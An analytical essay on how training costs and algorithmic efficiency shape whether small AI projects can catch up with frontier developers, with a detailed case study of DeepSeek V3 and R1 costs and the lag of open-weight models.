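Even the large budget in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, is small for a start-up. At $2 an hour for an H100, it now costs about $18,000, and the $10 million project has more than 500 times as much. If an improvement only helps in a 2023-sized run or larger, the project can use it today, and as chips get cheaper it will be able to use others that need runs it can't yet afford.

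The project's position relative to the frontier is less favourable. A run like Grok 4's uses about 70 times the project's compute. If someone published another improvement that depended on scale as strongly as the transformer did, the frontier developer would gain about four times as much from it (70 to the power 0.33 is about 4). A team with a seventieth of its rival's compute has an avoidable loss 33 per cent higher than the rival's on the LSTM's curve, and 46 per cent higher on the transformer's. Switching to the transformer therefore gives both teams better models but leaves the small team proportionally further behind.

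Some improvements favour small developers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper which found that filtering out poor data helps small runs but stops helping, and eventually hurts, as compute grows. But it also cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts rises with compute. They put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model can only learn from its successes if it sometimes succeeds, and small models often don't. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, but nobody has measured how it depends on scale as carefully as they have for pretraining loss.

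To overtake the frontier with a better method, the $10 million project would need a gain of more than 70-fold at its own budget. The transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, but the next best change that Gundlach and colleagues measured gave only 1.87-fold. Seven improvements of that size would be enough if their gains multiplied, but the experiments suggest that they wouldn't. A typical small team also has less compute and probably gets less out of it. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, every major developer has a higher estimated efficiency than the small developers used as the baseline, although the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to rule out no advantage.

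If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a legal ceiling on training runs would also stay effective for longer. One proposal for an international agreement sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the $10 million project would exceed. It would also restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. Forethought argues that this fall would be slower if nobody could train larger models, so there would be less need to restrict research.

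None of this rules out the kind of discovery Byrnes is waiting for, and he finds some encouragement in it. Greenblatt guesses that a first version would be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Byrnes replies that once researchers had the transformer, they came close to its best efficiency fairly quickly. He wouldn't count the factor of 8 for data in the nanochat comparison, since he expects the new AI to learn without a large store of human text. That leaves factors of 5 for algorithms and 2.5 for engineering, which multiply to about 12 over seven years. This is far less than a thousand, but the comparison starts with GPT-2, which came out nearly two years after the transformer, when researchers had already made some of the easiest improvements.

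## The falling cost of a fixed capability and the rising cost of the frontier

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote nanochat, which cut the cost of matching GPT-2 from $43,000 to $73. According to his figures, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on a server with eight H100s. A week later, nanochat's leaderboard listed a time of 2.76 hours, which lowers the cost to about $66.

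In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy calculates that the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, which he thinks is an underestimate. Over the same period, the cost of the largest training runs rose. Grok 4's training run in 2025 cost about 11,000 times as much as GPT-2's. A budget of $73 would have covered about a six-hundredth of GPT-2's training cost in 2019, but only about a seven-millionth of Grok 4's.

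### How fast developers catch up

GPT-2 was a weak model, and the cost of matching stronger ones may fall at a different rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability already reached. Its compute figures come from Epoch AI, and its measure of capability is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

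MIRI calculated the yearly fall for scores on the index from 5 to 60, in steps of five. For each score, it found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than the one before. It plotted the compute of these models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and the slope of the best-fitting line gave the yearly fall. The median was a 16-fold fall each year. An average that gives more weight to the scores with better data was 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title. At these rates, the compute needed for a given score halves every two to three months.

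Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the trend. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it after training with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 11 times less compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model is more expensive to use because it reasons at length before it answers. Running it through the whole index cost about $38 by the post's estimate, 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

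A commenter on the post objected that the result was largely due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look unusually efficient by comparison. When MIRI excluded both models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

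But the method is still fragile. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. The yearly rates for single scores range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Including models with less certain compute estimates, such as Grok 4, gives a rate of 26 quadrillion-fold for a score of 50. Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, it also tends to pick models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold a year for this reason.

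The commenter also raised objections that a rerun can't settle. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, so a newer model may be less able than an older one with the same score. Newer models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which moves some of the cost from training to use. MIRI accepts the first two as limitations but counts reasoning training as real progress, like the switch to transformers.

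The two sides' forecasts were fairly close. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, while the commenter's forecast works out at about 13-fold. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their work on combining benchmarks and found a median of about 10-fold, though they considered it unreliable. About 10-fold a year seems a reasonable guess for catch-up progress in this period, and 3-fold is probably too low.

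### What users pay

There is much more data on the price of running models than on the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying each model's price per token, taken from old price lists in the Internet Archive, by the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

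Some of this fall comes from cheaper chips, and some from companies accepting lower profits. To exclude the effect of lower profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company may run these models and sell access to them, so nobody can charge much more than the models cost to run. After also removing the effect of better hardware, they attribute a fall of about 3-fold a year to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure for GPQA Diamond and gives it a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

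Over the same period, running the best available models through a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did overall.

Estimates of the price decline differ widely because they cover different AI models. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu tracked list prices across the market, while Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance.

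Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data don't show whether it rose or fell. The only available counts of how many tokens each model uses per task came from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

A small team only needs the cheapest route to a capability, so the 13-fold figure is more relevant to it than the 40 per cent figure. But the 13-fold figure measures the price of using models, which can fall much faster than the cost of training them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a small network for longer, which makes training more expensive.

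### Access and performance

Whichever rate is right, the leader benefits from cheaper training too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function *f*ₕ turns an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ turns operations into performance, and it improves as algorithms get better. An improvement in either lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect.

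The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a capability costs $10 billion today and costs fall 10-fold a year. A company with $1 billion to spend on a run gets it after one year, the $10 million project after three, and a hobbyist with $100,000 after five. By the fifth year, the company's $1 billion buys a run that would have cost $100 trillion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these capabilities then spread to everyone else.

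### How long the small team waits

If a capability costs *B* when the leader first reaches it, and the cost then falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with a budget of *b* can afford it after

$$T = \frac{\ln(B/b)}{\ln r}$$

years. For a capability that costs $1 billion today and a budget of $100,000, *B*/*b* is 10,000. At *r* = 3 the wait is 9.21/1.10, or 8.4 years.

The leader's budget will probably rise above $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continues, a capability first reached five years from now will cost the leader about $80 billion.

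| Yearly fall in cost (*r*) | Wait with $100,000, for a capability reached today | Wait with $10 million, for a capability reached today | Wait with $10 million, for a capability reached in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (as for GPT-2) | 10.1 years | 5.0 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 4.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 | 4.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
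| 60 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

(MIRI's rates are for compute alone. If chips also get about 1.4 times cheaper each year, a 16-fold fall in compute is a 22-fold fall in cost, and the waits are slightly shorter.)

The $10 million project eventually gets every capability, but it waits longer for each new one. Each year of growth in the leader's budget adds ln 2.4 / ln *r* years to the wait, or about ten months at *r* = 3 and two and a half months at *r* = 60.

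The small team can't reach a capability first at any value of *r*, because the leader's costs fall just as fast. The order can change only if the leader stops training better models altogether for longer than *T*. Holding its budget flat isn't enough, since better methods and cheaper chips would still improve what it gets for $1 billion.

The small team can also get ahead with a secret method that cuts the cost of training by more than the ratio of the two budgets, which is 100-fold against a leader with $1 billion. If the team takes a year to develop the method and the leader's budget grows 2.4-fold in that time, the method has to cut the cost by more than 240-fold.

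Large developers have secrets too, and probably more of them. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders have to rediscover the unpublished methods or wait for employees to change jobs, so *r* may well be lower for them than for the leader.

The high estimates of *r* also depend partly on the leader having reached the capability first. MIRI deliberately includes models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones. This is reasonable for predicting how soon a capability will spread, but the first team to build a superintelligence couldn't learn from the outputs of an existing one.

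### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

A small team that always comes second might still end up only slightly behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen because extra compute buys less and less. They start from a scaling law in which the loss depends on compute alone:

$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

Two developers begin with $1,000 each, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP. One always spends $1,000 on a run, and the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both of them. In effect, the compute behind the first developer's runs therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the compute behind the second's grows 14-fold. The difference between their losses after *t* years is

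$$\Delta L = 0.85\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

where 0.85 is how far both start above the floor of 1.7.

| Year | Growing budget | Loss above the floor, fixed $1,000 budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

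Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives the time at which the large developer's advantage peaks:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{0.155\,\ln 3.57}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln 14}{\ln 3.92}\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

After that the advantage shrinks, even though the gap between the budgets keeps growing. By year 20 the large developer would be spending about as much as the world produces in a year. In reality its budget would have to level off long before then, which would help the small developer.

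Gundlach and colleagues had little data to test this with. By 2025, the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. When they instead grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the argument assumes that every model is learning to predict the same body of human text, and that there is only so much to learn from it. They aren't sure that it applies to models trained by reinforcement learning or on self-generated data, because such models may learn things that aren't in the text. This is a serious limit, since much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

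The table also shows that the ratio of the small developer's loss above the floor to the large developer's grows from about 2 in year 3 to 7 in year 10 and 52 in year 20. The difference between the two losses shrinks over the same period, so whether the small developer is catching up depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters.

All three researchers returned to this question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no limit and grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If Altman is right that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, it has no limit and grows too fast for the gap to close. The large developer's lead would increase by the same amount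 every year.

Take two AIs that work through a task step by step. One makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and the other on 0.1 per cent. On a test of single steps they score 99 and 99.9 per cent, which looks like a tie. But if any mistake ruins the task, the longest task that an AI can finish half the time has about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, where *ε* is the error rate. That is 69 steps for the first AI and 693 for the second. A superintelligence would be useful, or dangerous, largely because it could carry out long projects, so the second comparison seems closer to what matters here.

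In some areas, the gap between small and large systems has closed for practical purposes. A phone is enough for someone who only wants to beat people at chess. A bigger computer may still beat the phone, and that kind of advantage matters wherever AIs compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, because even a very small edge can be enough to win.

Fogelson and colleagues also stress that their result is about the long run. Even where the gap eventually closes, it usually widens first and may stay wide for a long time. If a large developer builds superintelligence during that time, the gap will close too late to affect who is first.

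### Whether it matters who is second

For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model is good enough, for example, to reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. It then matters little that a richer developer has a better model. Similarly, some fixed amount of training compute, adjusted for better methods, might be enough to produce superintelligence.

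Suppose the required run costs $10 billion when the leader first completes it. The $10 million project could afford it 6.3 years later at *r* = 3, 3 years later at *r* = 10 and 1.7 years later at *r* = 60. Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which only a few large developers have the most capable models a "governance window", because governments have few organisations to watch. They also point out that this period gives those developers a chance to accumulate power.

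If Bostrom is right that the rise to superintelligence might take only hours or days, the first superintelligence will have had years to stop the small team before that team can build its own. If progress is slower, the leader could use its lead to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the leader's AI could find and fix security flaws before weaker AIs can exploit them. They doubt this would work in every field, because even a very capable AI might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. A second or a hundredth superintelligence could therefore still do great harm, and a government that watched only the largest developer would miss it.

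A small team could also be the first to reach a fixed threshold if the large developers all stopped short of it, because of a treaty or out of fear. The cost of the run would keep falling for anyone who carried on. A run that cost $10 billion on the day they stopped would come within the $10 million project's budget after the same 6.3 years at *r* = 3. Restrictions on computing would then only delay superintelligence, unless governments lowered the limit as methods improved, as Yudkowsky proposed. But the delay might be considerably longer than 6.3 years, because *r* would probably fall once the large developers stopped training bigger models for others to learn from.

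## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of low-cost frontier training

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the best-known follower with very low training costs. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones, and reported that the training had cost less than $6 million. In January 2025 it added R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Investors feared that rivals could match Silicon Valley this cheaply, and markets lost about $1 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. On DeepSeek's figures, a small project with $10 million could have paid for V3's training run and had more than $4 million left.

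### How DeepSeek got to $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of each training stage by multiplying the hours that Nvidia H800 chips spent on it by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with about the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
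|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining took about

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

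That is a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and about half of what the $10 million project can afford. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, it averages 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or 34 per cent of peak speed, which is normal for a large run. Outsiders can check the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to rely on the company's own figure for the number of tokens.

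DeepSeek also says that the total leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. In one of those experiments, DeepSeek tested the less precise arithmetic it later used for V3 by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and comparing the results with ordinary training. The larger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. At the same speed and price, the comparison for that model alone would have cost about $400,000.

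People often compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports that Llama's final run took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 and would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. Nearly all of the difference comes from Llama's design, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text. By this rough count, training V3 took about an eleventh as much arithmetic as training Llama, and DeepSeek's chips did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's.

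### Where the savings came from

V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that processes every token. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 5.5 per cent of them for each token. Using all of them would take 18 times as much computing.

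A few experts may attract most of the tokens, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty to the training loss when experts are used unevenly, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mostly on a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment affected only which experts got a token, not how much their outputs counted.

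A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight H100s can hold. The experts are therefore spread across many machines, and tokens must travel between them. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as long communicating as computing. Its engineers wrote software that does both at once, and they limited each token to at most four servers.

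DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can reduce the accuracy of every number scaled with it. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier would affect only its own group, and added up the results at higher precision. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

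Even so, V3's training doesn't seem to have run faster per chip than Llama's. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication software probably mainly made up for the slower links and the heavy traffic between experts. Without that arithmetic and software, mixture-of-experts would have saved much less.

Multi-head latent attention, another technique that people often credit for V3's low price, saves money mostly after training. As a transformer generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier token to use when processing later ones. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version of these numbers and reconstructs the full version when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the reduction in storage as up to 93.3 per cent. This makes V3 much cheaper to run, and it would also have helped with training R1, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate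 millions of long answers.

Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most important techniques work best at scale. His team at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Multi-query attention, a simpler way to save the same kind of memory, gave no gain in training at that size. Mixture-of-experts, the source of V3's largest saving, was too expensive for them to test, so his claim about it rests on other people's work. The two studies that Forethought cites support him, since the gain from mixture-of-experts rises with compute in both. If he is right, a team that copied V3's design for a much smaller model would save proportionally less than DeepSeek did.

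### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 that models do much better at maths and programming if they reason at length before answering, but it didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek published its own method four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started from V3 as it was after pretraining, and gave it questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A fixed rule rewarded the correct ones, with a smaller matter of formatting scored alongside. Each answer's reward *r* then became an advantage *A*, which measures how much better that answer did than the other attempts at the same question:

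$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the words in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, while limiting how far one step can change the model. An older method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek compared the answers with one another instead, which saved the cost of the second network.

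After 10,400 training steps and more than five million answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Nobody had rewarded length, but the answers grew much longer because the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. This version, R1-Zero, learned without any worked solutions from people. It tended to mix Chinese and English, so DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training for R1.

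The method depends on a good starting model. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question 15.6 per cent of the time has about a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 tries, compared with under 2 per cent for a model that solves it 0.1 per cent of the time. V3's pretraining data also included a lot of mathematical reasoning.

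DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in September 2025, in the supplement to a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, creating training examples took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000. The hours for R1-Zero and R1 match the run times DeepSeek reported, which were about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips.

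Many headlines gave $294,000 as the cost of the whole model, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that this figure excludes V3. The two cost $5.87 million in total. DeepSeek first tried R1's training method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older chips, and doesn't give a cost for that trial.

### The company behind the run

DeepSeek credited about 200 people for work on V3. Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit. The company took no outside money until June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

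It is uncertain how many chips DeepSeek had. The company describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published days after R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and the less capable H20s. He warns that outsiders can't be sure of the number. He puts the chips' total cost at about $1 billion and suspects that some were smuggled.

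Training V3 used about 16 per cent of DeepSeek's yearly computing capacity if the company had only the 2,048 chips, and about 0.6 per cent if it had 50,000. With 50,000, it would have had a very large amount of computing left for experiments. Estimates of V3's full cost also vary widely, and The Decoder gives a range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. If experiments took up most of the computing for V3, as they did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the total was more than $11 million, which already exceeds the limit for a small project.

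### Whether V3 was on the expected cost curve

Amodei doesn't dispute the price of the training run. He argues that people compared it with the wrong thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that V3 came close to, was mid-sized and cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He combined his estimate of a fourfold efficiency gain each year with a judgement that V3 was worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two in compute, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about

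$$4 \times 2 = 8$$

times less than Sonnet. V3's $5.576 million would be exactly on this trend if Sonnet had cost $45 million. If Sonnet had cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicts. On his reading, DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money, as one would expect of a capable company at that date. The only new thing was that the company was Chinese.

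Amodei also argued that American companies would use efficiency gains like DeepSeek's to build better models instead of spending less, because a more intelligent model is worth so much. He said R1 was cheap because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that nobody had spent much on it yet. Several companies could match one another for a while, in his view, but this would end once the leaders spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage of training.

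He was a competitor arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also didn't disclose Sonnet's exact cost, and both factors in his calculation are his own guesses. But Mertens and colleagues' low estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency is consistent with his claim, and his fourfold rate is slower than most estimates of catch-up progress from that period.

Supporters of lean laboratories can accept most of his numbers. If V3 was on the normal cost curve, a company without outside investors kept up with the normal rate of progress while using chips that American export rules had made worse. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the combined cost of V3 and R1 substantially below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. Costs also fall only when somebody finds improvements, and DeepSeek found several with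 far less money than OpenAI.

R1 is the best evidence for this view. It scored 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the December 2024 version of o1 scored 63.4. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5 and o1 scored 75.7. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but its lead in reasoning lasted only a few months. The team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. R1-Zero was trained to reason from checkable answers alone, and if that works, a poorer company doesn't need to pay experts to write out solutions.

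R1's $294,000 training cost is compatible with Amodei's 2024 forecast that a single model might one day cost over $100 billion. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the two figures and declared the forecast "completely shot down", but the forecast was about future leading models, and R1 matched abilities that already existed. The cost of matching existing abilities can fall while frontier budgets rise, as happened with GPT-2's abilities.

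The two sides disagree more about what counts as lean than about V3. DeepSeek spent little on its final training run, but Amodei estimates that its chip count was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies' counts. If he is right, DeepSeek was never lean in the sense that would matter to a small team. If it had only a few thousand chips, its achievement was much more impressive, but it still needed about 200 people and a cluster that would have cost nearly $100 million to build at the prices used earlier.

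### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek has remained close to the leaders, at least on some tests. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters that anyone may download. It then began routing requests for its V4 Pro model to Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

An update followed on 17 October. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, from a Chinese state newspaper, reports the company's own results:

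| | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software development) | 77.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 60.5 | 50.3 | – |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.59 to $1.19 | $25 | $20 |

DeepSeek chose these tests and ran them itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside evidence suggested the September version offered better value for money, but not a clear lead in intelligence. The comparison also leaves out the GPT-6 models, which OpenAI had begun to release by then. So DeepSeek may match closed models from a few months earlier on particular kinds of work, but the results don't show that it had caught up with the best ones. The prices are also weak evidence about training costs, since American companies charge much more than their models cost to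 run.

DeepSeek has since become much larger. In October 2026 it raised about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei AI chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. That is 78 times as many chips as V3's cluster had, although Amodei considered Huawei's best chips in early 2025 substantially less capable than Nvidia's. By late November the company had an implied value of $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. It is still less well funded than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each raised more than $100 billion.

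Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many of the new chips will go to training, so this is not clearly an admission that cheap training was never going to be enough. It could be one, since few people know more than Liang about how to train a good model cheaply, and he has reportedly told investors that he cares more about advancing the technology than about making money. But DeepSeek also needs chips to run a popular service. Its servers were down for about five hours in October, and some experts blamed a shortage of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model*.

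### Could a garage have done it?

The hobbyist with eight H100s would need about 40 years to repeat V3's training, and couldn't fit the finished model into the server's memory. The $10 million project could rent enough chips to do the run in under two months, but it would have to get everything right the first time. DeepSeek could do that only because it had already tested the main parts of the design in V2, written its own training software and tried the risky steps on smaller models. It never had to go back and repeat part of V3's pretraining, but a new team with money for one attempt couldn't count on the same result.

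DeepSeek also knew that its goal was achievable, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already existed when it trained V3, and o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful reasoning. A team trying to build the first superintelligence would have no such example to follow. DeepSeek may also have learned more directly from its rivals' models, since some web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

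DeepSeek's case suggests that a company with hundreds of millions of dollars can stay within about a year of the frontier, with a final training run that costs a small fraction of the leader's. If a large American company built the first superintelligence and nothing stopped its competitors, DeepSeek or a company like it might well build the next one.

Getting there first would be much harder. Two months after V3 came out, xAI released Grok 3, trained with about 140 times as much compute. V3's techniques came nowhere near making up for that difference, and DeepSeek had already published the main ones, so its rivals could use them too.

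## Starting from a model that someone else trained

A small project doesn't need to repeat V3's training run, because V3 is an open-weight model that anyone may download and change. This can save a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, that run would cost about $8 million, most of the $10 million project's budget. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, although Grok 4 used 86 times as much training compute.

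A team that downloads a model someone else trained can spend its whole budget on improving it. A team could also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal a model that its developer never meant to release. But in each case, the team starts at a level that someone else has already reached.

### How far behind the open models are

Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and let customers use the models only through a service the developer controls. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the record of closed ones, and found an average lag of four months. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it isn't significantly worse than the closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in points was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI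 released eight months apart.

Even six months may be too short, because open models do better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Tuning to the tests and leaked questions, which also complicate estimates of catch-up progress, may explain the difference. (The private figure may be a little high, since outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which lowers their scores.)

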